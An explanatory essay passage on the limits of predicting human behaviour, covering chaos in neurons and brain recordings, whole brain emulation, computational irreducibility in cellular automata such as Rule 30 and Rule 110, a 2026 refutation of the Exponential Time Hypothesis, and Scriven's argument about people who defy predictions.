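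*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L(*V* − *E*_L)

Here *V* is the voltage, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current the experimenter injects. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each *g* is the largest possible conductance for that current, and each *E* is the voltage at which the current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each follows its own equation, which depends on *V*. Nothing in the model is random, because it averages over a huge number of channels. Yet the model neuron can rest, fire regularly or fire chaotically, depending on the conditions.

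Real axons behave similarly. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014), the squid axon rests at some sodium concentrations, fires repeatedly at others, and bursts unpredictably in between. Some of these experiments used conditions that no living squid would encounter, but AI Impacts cites single neurons in other animals that behave chaotically under more natural conditions. Some chaotic neurons become regular once they join a network, while cells in the guinea pig's inferior olive, a part of the brain, oscillate regularly alone but become chaotic together. Prediction errors there double every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

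### How far one spike spreads

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire so irregularly that their spikes look random. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky explained in 1996 how a network without any randomness could produce this. Suppose each neuron receives about *K* excitatory inputs, which raise its voltage, and a similar number of inhibitory ones, which lower it. Each input changes the voltage by about 1/√*K* of the threshold for firing. Total excitation is then about √*K* times the threshold, or about 32 times for *K* = 1,000, so the neuron would fire constantly if inhibition did not cancel nearly all of it. The network settles by itself at firing rates where excitation and inhibition almost balance. The number of active inputs still fluctuates by about √*K*, which changes the voltage by about √*K* × 1/√*K* = 1 times the threshold. Each neuron fires when a fluctuation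 carries it over the threshold, which happens at irregular times.

In this model, two copies of the network that differ in the state of one neuron soon have completely different patterns of spikes. Their average firing rates still match, and follow changes in outside input quickly and smoothly, so a network's firing rates can be predictable even when its spikes are chaotic.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tested the amplification in living rats. They recorded from inside neurons in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If it connects to 1,500 neurons, the extra spike only has to raise each one's chance of firing by about 2 percentage points. If each of the 28 spikes then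 caused 28 more, the fifth round would produce 17 million and the rat would have a seizure. Inhibitory neurons prevent this because they also receive extra spikes and suppress the activity that follows. The disturbance therefore mostly rearranges later spikes without adding many to the total.

London and colleagues calculated from this amplification that a neuron's voltage must fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. This noise is substantial, since a resting neuron typically needs a rise of around 15 millivolts to fire. They concluded that the cortex can compute reliably only if it uses a rate code, in which information lies in how often neurons fire and not in the exact timing, or if it relies on large, sudden jumps in voltage, which they rarely saw.

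*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) used patterned light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake mice while a microscope tracked 100 to 300 neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. Earlier estimates had put the share of affected neighbours below 1%. The response grew roughly as the number of triggered spikes to the power 0.3, so seven spikes had less than twice the effect of one. About 60% of the time, a computer could identify from the other neurons' activity which of up to ten cells the light had targeted, but this information vanished soon after the light went off. The overall variability of the neighbours' firing didn't change.

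Nobody can add a single spike and track its effects across a whole human brain, but *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation of 3.5 million simplified neurons, which represent a small column of tissue in each of 34 areas of one hemisphere. Adding one spike changed the firing in every area in less than 50 milliseconds. That speed depends on the model's wiring, which the researchers partly inferred from macaque data, and the model's synapses never fail to transmit a spike.

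Amplification can produce orderly activity as well as disorder. In the cortex of turtles, one to three spikes from a single neuron can trigger a reliably repeated sequence of activity (*Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity*). Some cortical neurons are also much less noisy than the rat results suggest. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice that were actively feeling with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and their number often varied as little as mathematically possible. In less controlled experiments, small unrecorded movements by the animal may account for much of the apparent noise.

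A single neuron can affect behaviour. Stimulating one cell in a rat's motor cortex can make a whisker move, and rats can learn to report the stimulation of one cell in the barrel cortex, though *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes the second effect as weak. The experimenters used a rapid train of spikes in trained animals, so the result doesn't show that one stray spike normally changes what a rat does.

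### Chaos or noise?

When an animal sees the same picture a hundred times, its neurons respond differently each time. A common measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count across trials divided by its mean. It equals 1 when spikes occur at random at a fixed average rate, and exceeds 1 when the underlying rate also changes from trial to trial.

In 2010, a large group of neuroscientists combined 14 sets of recordings from seven areas of the cortex in monkeys and cats. In every set, variability fell when a stimulus appeared, whether the animal was awake or anaesthetised. Neurons that fire faster also tend to fire more regularly, which alone could have produced the result. The group ruled this out by comparing only data with the same distribution of average firing rates before and after the stimulus. They concluded that input stabilises the state of the cortex.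 The electrical activity of human brains shows the same effect. In four experiments, each run twice, a year apart, *The Magnitude of Trial-By-Trial Neural Variability Is Reproducible over Time* found that variability dropped between 150 and 400 milliseconds after a stimulus.

Later work has found exceptions. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* reports that very small stimuli raise variability in many neurons of the macaque visual cortex. *Stimulus presentation can enhance spiking irregularity across subcortical and cortical regions* (2022) separated the variability of the firing rate from the irregularity of individual spikes, and found that a stimulus reduces rate variability but can increase spiking irregularity. A stimulus can therefore make firing rates easier to predict even when it makes the exact spikes harder to predict.

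None of this settles whether the variability is chaos or true noise. *Where's the Noise?* describes a simulated network with no randomness that still produces noise-like firing, including the drop in variability when a stimulus appears. Scalp recordings don't settle the question either. Each electrode picks up millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic, since some kinds of noise would look the same. Epileptic seizures are the clearest case of chaos in a whole brain, because so many neurons fire together that a few variables can describe the activity. During a seizure, prediction errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The distinction matters less for forecasting than it seems, because a brain very likely has both chaos, which magnifies unknown details, and noise, which adds new ones.

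The longest recordings come from *A week in the life of the human brain* (Wang, G'Sell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded twenty people with epilepsy for 75 to 283 hours each, using 80 to 126 electrodes inside each person's skull, while the patients talked, slept and looked at screens in hospital. Every five seconds, the researchers measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain was coordinated. This pattern of coordination stayed fairly stable for minutes or hours and then changed in a rapid burst, often when the person began or stopped some activity. During a burst, brain activity took a path about nine times as long as the direct route from the old pattern to the new one. When the same transition happened twice, the path was different each time, and its first half gave little indication of where it would end. A mathematical test for chaos also gave higher scores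 during the bursts.

Brain activity was much more orderly before and after a switch between activities. Wang and colleagues trained a program on one day's recordings, and it could then identify from another day's recordings whether the person was socialising, using a screen or handling an object. In all twenty people, brain activity tended to drift back towards a common resting pattern, and its slowest changes tracked how awake and outwardly attentive the person was. The program recognised what people were already doing, which is easier than forecasting what they will do next. The five-second measurements also miss individual spikes, and noise can raise the score on a chaos test. Even so, the study suggests that brain activity is least predictable when a person is switching between activities.

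### Would a perfect copy drift away within a second?

AI Impacts bases its one-second estimate on measured Lyapunov times, the times in which errors grow by a fixed factor, which are typically below a second for chaos in neurons. These times alone don't establish a one-second limit, because the horizon formula also depends on the size of the starting error. If an error must grow ten-billion-fold before it matters, it has to double 33 times, which takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds at the rate measured in the guinea pig's olive and 10 to 17 seconds at the rate measured in seizures.

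Synaptic noise provides a stronger argument. In round numbers, the human cortex has ten billion neurons, each firing once a second and reaching 1,000 synapses, which makes ten billion attempted transmissions every millisecond. If each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, two perfect copies of a cortex would differ in about five billion of them within the first millisecond. Since a single added spike spreads through the simulated human cortex in under 50 milliseconds, the copies' exact spikes would probably stop matching well before a second had passed.

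Suppose someone asks both copies of a person their sister's name. Their neurons fire in different patterns, but both copies give the same name. If the questioner asks for a random number between one and a hundred, their answers may differ immediately. Over an hour of conversation, small differences in wording would draw different replies, and the copies would gradually end up in different situations. They would still have the same memories and much the same opinions. Identical surroundings would also keep their behavior similar for a while, because receiving the same input tends to make the two brains' responses more alike.

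The one-second limit is therefore plausible for the path of every spike, but no experiment supports applying it to behaviour in general.

### What shields behaviour from the noise

Averaging is the simplest protection. If 10,000 neurons carry the same signal and their noise is independent, their average is 100 times less noisy than one neuron. Neurons share inputs, however, so their noise is partly correlated. With a correlation of *c* between each pair, the noise in the average of *N* neurons is

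σ√(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*)

where σ is the noise in one neuron. For *c* = 0.1, the noise never falls below about a third of σ, however many neurons take part. Averaging therefore removes the effect of a failed synapse but not that of a fluctuation in alertness, which affects millions of neurons together.

Stable states also help protect the network from noise. A network may have an attractor, a pattern of activity to which it returns after a small push, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* explains the drop in variability after a stimulus with a model in which the stimulus holds the network near one such pattern. Noise has no lasting effect while the network stays inside the bowl, but a larger fluctuation, or a small one near the rim, can push it into another state.

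Noise affects a decision more when the options are closer in appeal. Suppose a person chooses whichever option feels better at the moment, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to the comparison. If their usual preference for coffee over tea is worth 3σ, they pick tea about once in 740 times. If it is worth 0.5σ, they pick tea 31% of the time, and if they have no preference, noise alone determines the choice. Most everyday decisions are probably closer to the first case. But a close decision can have large consequences, as when someone torn between two jobs accepts one.

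Habits strengthen preferences of this kind, and people pursuing a goal correct errors after they occur, so noise often affects how they reach the goal more than whether they reach it. Someone reaching for a cup moves their arm slightly differently each time, but they watch their hand and adjust until they have hold of it. Over a longer period, a student who wants to become a doctor and fails an exam usually takes it again.

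AI Impacts compare the brain with a digital computer, whose circuits keep atomic noise from affecting the program by forcing every bit to be either 0 or 1. They argue that no level of the brain shuts out noise in this way, because chaos can occur at every scale. Even so, microscopic noise need not always affect behaviour, because attractors, habits and goals can absorb noise that the neurons don't filter out.

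### Identical animals that behave differently

Noise can also have lasting effects while a brain is growing. Animals with the same genes and upbringing can be used to test this. David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf (2017) studied the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself. They separated the young directly after birth and raised them alone in nearly identical tanks. The fish still developed substantial and consistent differences in behaviour, and the differences were no larger among fish raised in company.

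Julia Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred mice together in a large enclosure and tracked their movements. As the mice aged, they differed more in how much they explored, and those that covered more ground had grown more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. This experiment is weaker evidence of molecular chance, because small early differences could have led the mice to different experiences in the same enclosure.

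Gerit Linneweber and colleagues (2020) found a physical cause of differences in behaviour between individual fruit flies. One group of neurons in the fly's visual system grows slightly differently on the left and the right, and the degree of asymmetry isn't inherited. Flies with a greater asymmetry walked more directly towards an object. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the link between wiring and behaviour disappeared. When they created an asymmetry, the flies kept a straighter course.

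Nobody could have predicted these flies' behaviour from their genes and upbringing, however good the data, but someone who examined a fly's brain or watched it walk could predict quite a lot. Developmental noise limits what a forecaster can know about an individual before it develops, but the noise leaves a stable trace, so the adult is no less predictable. For the same reason, a model of human brains in general would lack much of what distinguishes one person from another.

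### Emulating a typical human and forecasting a particular one

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a brain on a computer. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos might make this far harder or even impossible. If a neuron's behaviour is chaotic, a simple model of it may not be good enough, and the emulation may have to model the neuron's proteins and perhaps their atoms. AI Impacts list estimates of the computing power required, which are about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a neuron-level model and 10⁴³ for one that includes the random motion of molecules. They also suspect that chaos is essential to some of what brains do, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it.

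The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Heninger and Johnson that people can reliably do improbable things, such as travelling to the moon, so their brains must contain learning methods that pick up regularities in the world. He argued that chaos has no predictable useful effects beyond those of a random-number generator, so a program could use one instead. The human cortex simulation already does something similar by using random spikes to replace input from the neurons it leaves out.

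Chaos in a rabbit's sense of smell may be part of a memory system, and not just a source of random numbers. AI Impacts describes experiments in which the firing in a rabbit's olfactory bulb was chaotic until the animal recognised a smell, and then settled into a rhythm specific to that smell. According to Nautilus, however, Walter Freeman, who led this research, drew extreme conclusions from limited data. A computer can also run chaotic equations. It can't reproduce the exact activity of a particular rabbit's brain, but it doesn't need to in order to recognise smells.

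How much chaos matters therefore depends on the purpose of the emulation. A forum post, *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long periods. Such a program could make different choices from any real person and still meet this definition, just as a climate model can produce realistic storms that never happened. Replicating a specific person is harder, and Shores argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that the replica would diverge from the original over time. Byrnes agrees that chaos matters for predicting one person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but calls this "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

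Statistical prediction of a particular person lies between these aims. A forecaster with a good emulation of someone could run it fifty times with different random numbers, as weather services do in ensemble forecasts. If the emulated person accepted a job offer in 45 of the runs, the forecaster could put the chance at about 90%. AI Impacts doubt that this would always work, because the range of possible behaviour might be enormous and its statistics might drift. They suggest that beyond a second or so, an emulation could do worse than the rules of thumb people already use to understand each other, much as a detailed weather model eventually does worse than climate records. A single run could well fail in this way, but averaging many runs of a sound model would largely avoid the problem. Getting a sound model is the greater difficulty, because the forecaster would have to measure the wiring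 and synapse strengths in one living person's brain, and no existing method can do that.

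## Processes that cannot be computed by a shortcut

A forecaster with exact data about a person and a perfect model of them could still fail if calculating the model's prediction took too long. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position ten years from now without calculating the positions in between.

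In *History of computational irreducibility*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram recalls formulating the idea by 1984. He published it in a physics journal the following year. In his account, scientists had usually blamed failed predictions on poor models or measurements, and had assumed that someone clever enough could always find a formula for what a good model implies.

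### A rule simple enough to run by hand

Wolfram came to the idea through cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that changes in steps. A cell's new colour depends only on its own present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is just a list of eight answers, and there are 256 possible rules. This is Rule 30:

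| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces these rows:

```
row 0    000010000
row 1    000111000
row 2    001100100
row 3    011011110
row 4    110010001
```

The middle cell of row 2, for example, is white because the three cells above it are all black. Each row is two cells wider than the last, so reaching row 1,000 means applying the rule about a million times. The left side of the pattern soon settles into stripes, but the column below the first black cell (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, …) looks like a series of coin tosses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the column's first billion.

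Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 in one entry of the table, where three black cells produce a black cell instead of a white one. Yet anyone can write down its thousandth row without computing the earlier ones. The row is 1110 repeated 500 times, followed by a 1.

How a process looks is a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a random starting row, the patterns look as disordered as Rule 30's. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of two cells was black at the start, the one 1,024 places to its left or the one 1,024 places to its right, so one comparison replaces 1,024 steps. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30, though that doesn't prove none exists.

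### What "no shortcut" means

Irreducibility is hard to define precisely. If a definition required every method of prediction to pass through exactly the same states as the process, a program could evade it by computing a slightly altered version of each state and converting only the last one back, even though it would do all the same work.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) closed this loophole. Let *T*(*n*) be the number of steps the fastest possible program needs to produce rows 1 to *n* in order. A second program counts as an "approximation" of the first if, while computing row *n*, it records data from which a fixed conversion program can quickly recover each earlier row. "Quickly" means that the number of steps becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average number of steps per row, as *n* grows. The automaton is irreducible if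 every program that correctly computes row *n*, for all *n*, is an approximation.

Zwirn and Delahaye then proved that no program can reach row *n* of an irreducible automaton in fewer than about *T*(*n*) steps, apart from a constant factor. By definition, any program that reaches row *n* leaves usable data about all the earlier rows. Converting these data into the rows themselves takes, in total, a negligible fraction of *T*(*n*) steps. The program and the conversions together produce every row in order, which takes at least *T*(*n*) steps, so the program alone must take almost that many.

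The definition applies to a single program that works for every *n*. For any one row, there is a very fast program that prints the stored answer.

This theorem shows what would follow if a process were irreducible, but not that any particular process is. Zwirn and Delahaye left that as an open problem, and their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers. Twelve years later, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still described the irreducibility of Rule 110 as not yet demonstrated.

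### What mathematicians have proved

Some problems certainly have no shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem implies, for example, that computers can solve some problems in about *n*² log² *n* steps that no program can solve in *n*² steps. The proof constructs such a problem by describing a program that takes any program as its input, runs it for the permitted number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No program within the limit can do the same job, because when given itself as input it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that nobody can therefore build a general predictor of programs that is much faster than running them.

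Matthew Cook connected this result to cellular automata by proving that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. However, Cook's construction ran far more slowly than the computers it simulated, so large shortcuts remained possible. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed most of the slowdown in 2006 and proved that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete". Roughly, this means that every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time can be turned into a question about the colour of some Rule 110 cell after a given number of steps. If a machine with many processors could always answer such questions in far fewer steps than the automaton takes, it could greatly speed up all those other problems too. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

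In 1990, Cristopher Moore identified a stronger kind of unpredictability by showing that a single particle moving through a suitably shaped three-dimensional force field can act as a universal computer. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similarly, no method can decide, for every starting position, whether Moore's particle will ever enter a certain region, even if the starting position is known exactly. This result has limited relevance to real objects. The particle's unlimited memory depends on its position having infinitely many meaningful digits, but noise in a real object leaves only a few dozen. The undecidable questions are also about whether something will ever happen, while a forecaster usually wants to know what will happen by some date.

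No comparable proof exists for Rule 30. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether finding the *n*th cell of the centre column takes at least about *n* steps of work. That question and two others about the column were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page on the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project website. Mathematicians have found order near the edges of the pattern. Every diagonal line of cells parallel to the right-hand edge repeats, with a period that is a power of 2. But the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column crosses a new diagonal in each row, so the repetition does not carry over to it. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proved that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the pattern starts from a finite number of black cells. A shortcut could still exist, because a column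 that never stops changing can be easy to calculate.

### When a hardness assumption fails

Much of what computer scientists believe about hard problems depends on assumptions like the one about Rule 110. One of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, recently turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

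In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a method in which the exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. The proof-checking system Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version that still refutes the hypothesis. An Anthropic model also found a refutation, which the company published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

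Many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis. They have lost their support but may still be true, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For example, the new method doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. The time hierarchy theorem is unaffected because it never relied on the hypothesis. P versus NP, the question of whether 3-SAT and thousands of related problems have truly fast solutions, was still open in December, when Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

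The refutation has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the method's settings that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the programs engineers already use. Theorems and conjectures that a problem is hard or easy for very large *n* can therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty at realistic sizes.

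### Limits of data and limits of computing

Chaos prevents a forecaster with imperfect data from predicting the twelfth bounce of a pinball, even with unlimited computing power. Irreducibility limits a forecaster whose data are perfect but whose computing power is limited, so more precise measurements would not help anyone find the billionth row of Rule 30.

Chaos and computational irreducibility can occur separately. The number-doubling rule described earlier is chaotic, but anyone who knew the starting number exactly could skip the intermediate steps. To find the state after a million steps, they would multiply the starting number by 2^1,000,000 and drop the whole-number part. Wolfram also points out in his historical note that chaos alone does not rule out a formula. A digital computer keeps atomic noise from affecting its results, but there may be no quicker way to learn the result of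 a long program than to run it.

Rule 30 seems to be both chaotic and computationally irreducible. Changing one cell in the starting row always causes a change that spreads right by one cell per step. A forecaster who misreads a single distant cell will eventually get the centre column wrong, however much computing power they have.

Wolfram regards irreducibility as the more fundamental limit. In *Intrinsic limits in science*, another note to his book, he suspects that the supposed limit from chaos only reflects an incomplete analysis of the system. That may be right for someone who could include every atom and every disturbance. But a forecaster inside the world cannot measure below the noise floor, so chaos still limits what they can predict.

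A superintelligence can overcome many computing limits by brute force, but no amount of computation will give it data that no instrument can collect.

### Fewer steps or faster steps

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but a faster computer can take those steps in less time. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a modern computer will finish a program sooner than an older one. If someone could build a simulator that ran 1,000 times faster than the person it simulated, it would cover an hour of that person's life in 3.6 seconds, even if the person's brain were perfectly irreducible, because it would still go through every step.

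Whether such a simulator is possible depends on how much detail it needs. The highest estimate quoted earlier for a neuron-level model was 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a machine that performed 10²⁰ could run the model 1,000 times faster than the brain. For a model that includes the random motion of molecules, the estimate was 10⁴³, and the same machine would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to simulate one second. Irreducibility would then be a decisive obstacle, though a forecaster who needed the position of every molecule would already have failed because that data could not be collected.

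A fast simulator also needs as input what the person will see and hear. It could simulate an hour ahead if they were alone in a quiet room. If they were about to take a phone call, it would have to simulate the caller as well, and then whatever the caller was reacting to. This takes more computing, but much of the extra work can run in parallel. Getting enough data about everyone else involved is again the harder problem.

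### Predicting the outline without the details

Predicting a system in less detail may not require simulating every step. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single new value that discarded some of the information, and looked for a new rule that predicted the blocks directly. For every possible starting row, simplifying the row and then running the new rule had to give exactly the same result as running the original automaton and then simplifying.

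They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, but if its cells are grouped in threes and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so every solid black region shrinks by one block at each end per step. A region of 20 black blocks therefore disappears after 10 steps of Rule 128, or 30 steps of Rule 146. One can calculate this without following the small-scale pattern. Weather networks that ignore individual eddies make a similar simplification, but only an approximate one.

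These results are weaker evidence about irreducible systems than they first appear. Nobody knows whether Rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld do count Rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. But the fully predictable description they found for it is trivial. The sequence 01010 can occur only in the starting row of Rule 110, so one can predict that it will be absent from every later row. They also combined Rule 110 and Rule 128 in one automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit. The letters are as hard to predict as Rule 110 and the digits are easy to predict, but neither affects the other. They couldn't simplify 16 rules, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether this was because their computers were too slow or for some deeper reason.

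Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore showed that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have some predictable large-scale features, but not that those features will be the ones a forecaster cares about. Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, argues much more broadly that irreducibility is no obstacle in any natural or social science that tests its theories against data. He says that physicists and chemists succeed by ignoring molecular detail, and that people likewise want to foresee the major turns in their health, love and work, not the time at which they will visit a shop. His examples from physics are convincing, but those from personal life are less so, because a major turn can depend on a small detail, such as whom someone happens to meet in a shop.

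### Does irreducibility guarantee unpredictability?

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examines several ways to define Wolfram's computational irreducibility precisely and argues that none of them guarantees unpredictability in the ordinary sense.

One interpretation relies on Turing's theorem that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Different methods might still each handle a large share of cases, and a scientist who wants to predict one kind of system does not need a method that works for all of them.

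Another group of interpretations, including Zwirn and Delahaye's, compares how the number of steps grows as *n* increases. Such comparisons are reliable only for large *n*. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with two programs that count bacteria as they divide. The first adds each new bacterium separately, so its work doubles with every generation. The second does a fixed amount of work per generation, much of it unnecessary. The second program takes far fewer steps in the long run, but the first is faster for about ten generations and so could be used to predict the second's output over that period.

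On a third interpretation, a process is irreducible if predicting it is as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes an estimate that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to find the shortest tour of 100 cities. This estimate is far too pessimistic because it assumes a crude method. In 2006 a team found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest possible. Moreover, only exact solutions are supposed to be this hard to find, and computer scientists have fast methods that find very good tours. A problem that is extremely hard in the worst case can still be manageable in most cases that people meet.

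Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if predictions must succeed in all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. No science meets these standards, and by the strictest one everything in nature would be unpredictable. Rain forecasts are useful even though they are sometimes wrong and never exact.

This argument shows that a process can be irreducible and still be predictable, but it doesn't show that any particular thing is predictable. Approximate answers are sometimes useless. For example, a code-breaker's key doesn't work if one digit is wrong. Most predictions about people can tolerate some error, but a plan can't if it depends on a long chain of specific reactions by specific people, as in AI Impacts' story of a remark that leads to nanofactories.

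### Wolfram's pockets of reducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram writes that every computationally irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that can be predicted with limited effort. He thinks science has succeeded largely by concentrating on these pockets, and that AI could help find more. But he denies that AI could ever predict everything. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which the computations in nature, brains and machines are all at most equally sophisticated. If so, no mind could systematically work out what the systems it studies will do before they do it.

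He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network was given the first half of each pattern and had to predict the second. It was usually right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, it was often roughly right but wrong in the details, and more training helped less and less. This result comes from one small network and one kind of training, so it doesn't prove that there was no shortcut. A program that applied the automaton's rule would have made no mistakes.

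Wolfram and his critics both accept that some features of complicated systems are easy to predict, but they differ over how often those features are the ones that matter. Wolfram argues that we can't always choose our questions, because nature determines some of them. Sornette expects that we will usually find a suitable description. Neither has a theorem that settles the question for predicting people, and Wolfram derives irreducibility in nature from a conjecture.

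### Has anyone shown that people are irreducible?

Nobody has shown that human behaviour is computationally irreducible, at the level of either neurons or choices. Zwirn and Delahaye raise the possibility that the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible, but only as a supposition to explore. A proof would require an exact rule for how a person develops, which nobody has. It would also require a different definition of irreducibility, because Zwirn and Delahaye's applies to processes that never end, and a human life does end. Most importantly, it would have to show that there is no shortcut to what a forecaster wants to know, such as how someone will vote, and not only that there is none to the exact pattern of spikes in their brain.

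People can deliberately make some of their choices hard to predict by a shortcut. Suppose a woman decides to go to a party only if the centre cell in row 1,000 of Rule 30 is black. If Rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can predict her choice without doing roughly the same calculation. Working by hand at one cell per second, she would need more than eleven days without a break, while an ordinary computer would need a small fraction of a second. If she used a computer too, she could choose a much later row, but a predictor could still do the same calculation unless she had far more computing power.

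Few people make decisions this way. Ordinary choices depend on a vast amount of unconscious processing, and nobody knows in general how much of it a forecaster could skip. Researchers can test this case by case, because every successful forecast from a few facts about a person is a shortcut. Someone who correctly predicts a neighbour's vote from how the neighbour voted in the last three elections reaches the answer in far fewer steps than the neighbour's brain will take.

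## People and markets that react to being predicted

People can react to being predicted, which makes them harder to predict even without chaos. A woman who hears how her neighbour expects her to vote may vote the other way out of irritation, whereas a storm doesn't change course when a meteorologist forecasts it. A forecast can also cause the event it describes. If savers hear that a bank is about to fail, they may all withdraw their money and cause the failure. People also have a reason to make themselves harder to predict when an opponent would gain by predicting them.

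### Defying a prediction

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some choices are unpredictable however much the predictor knows. He considered someone who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they get, a common situation in cards, business, love and war.

Announcing a prediction to such a person obviously ruins it, and a predictor can give it away without saying anything. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a bad driver reveals that he expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. The natural remedy is to keep the prediction secret, but Scriven argued that even this can fail:

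1. The predictor infers the person's choice from a certain body of information.
2. The person knows what that information is, and can work out everything that follows from it before having to choose.
3. If the information implies that the person will choose tea, they discover this and choose something else.
4. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

The predictor can't succeed by reversing its prediction, because the person can work out the reversal too. It may succeed if it knows a fact the person doesn't. Scriven accepted this, but replied that once the person learns the fact as well, a new set of predictions becomes impossible. A third party could also predict the outcome by watching both of them, unless the person wants to defy the third party too. If the only options are tea and coffee, the person can't defy both observers when one predicts tea and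 the other coffee.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of the person's calculation, which tries to duplicate the predictor's. Suppose that each side can finish only if it can do at least a million more steps than the other. Then for any given predictor, there could be a person with enough computing power to defy it, and for any given person, a predictor with enough to predict them. But Scriven's argument needs a pair in which both finish, and no such pair exists. If the predictor fails only because it ran out of computing power, a better predictor might have succeeded.

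Giving the person unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Both would calculate forever unless the hidden assumption is true.

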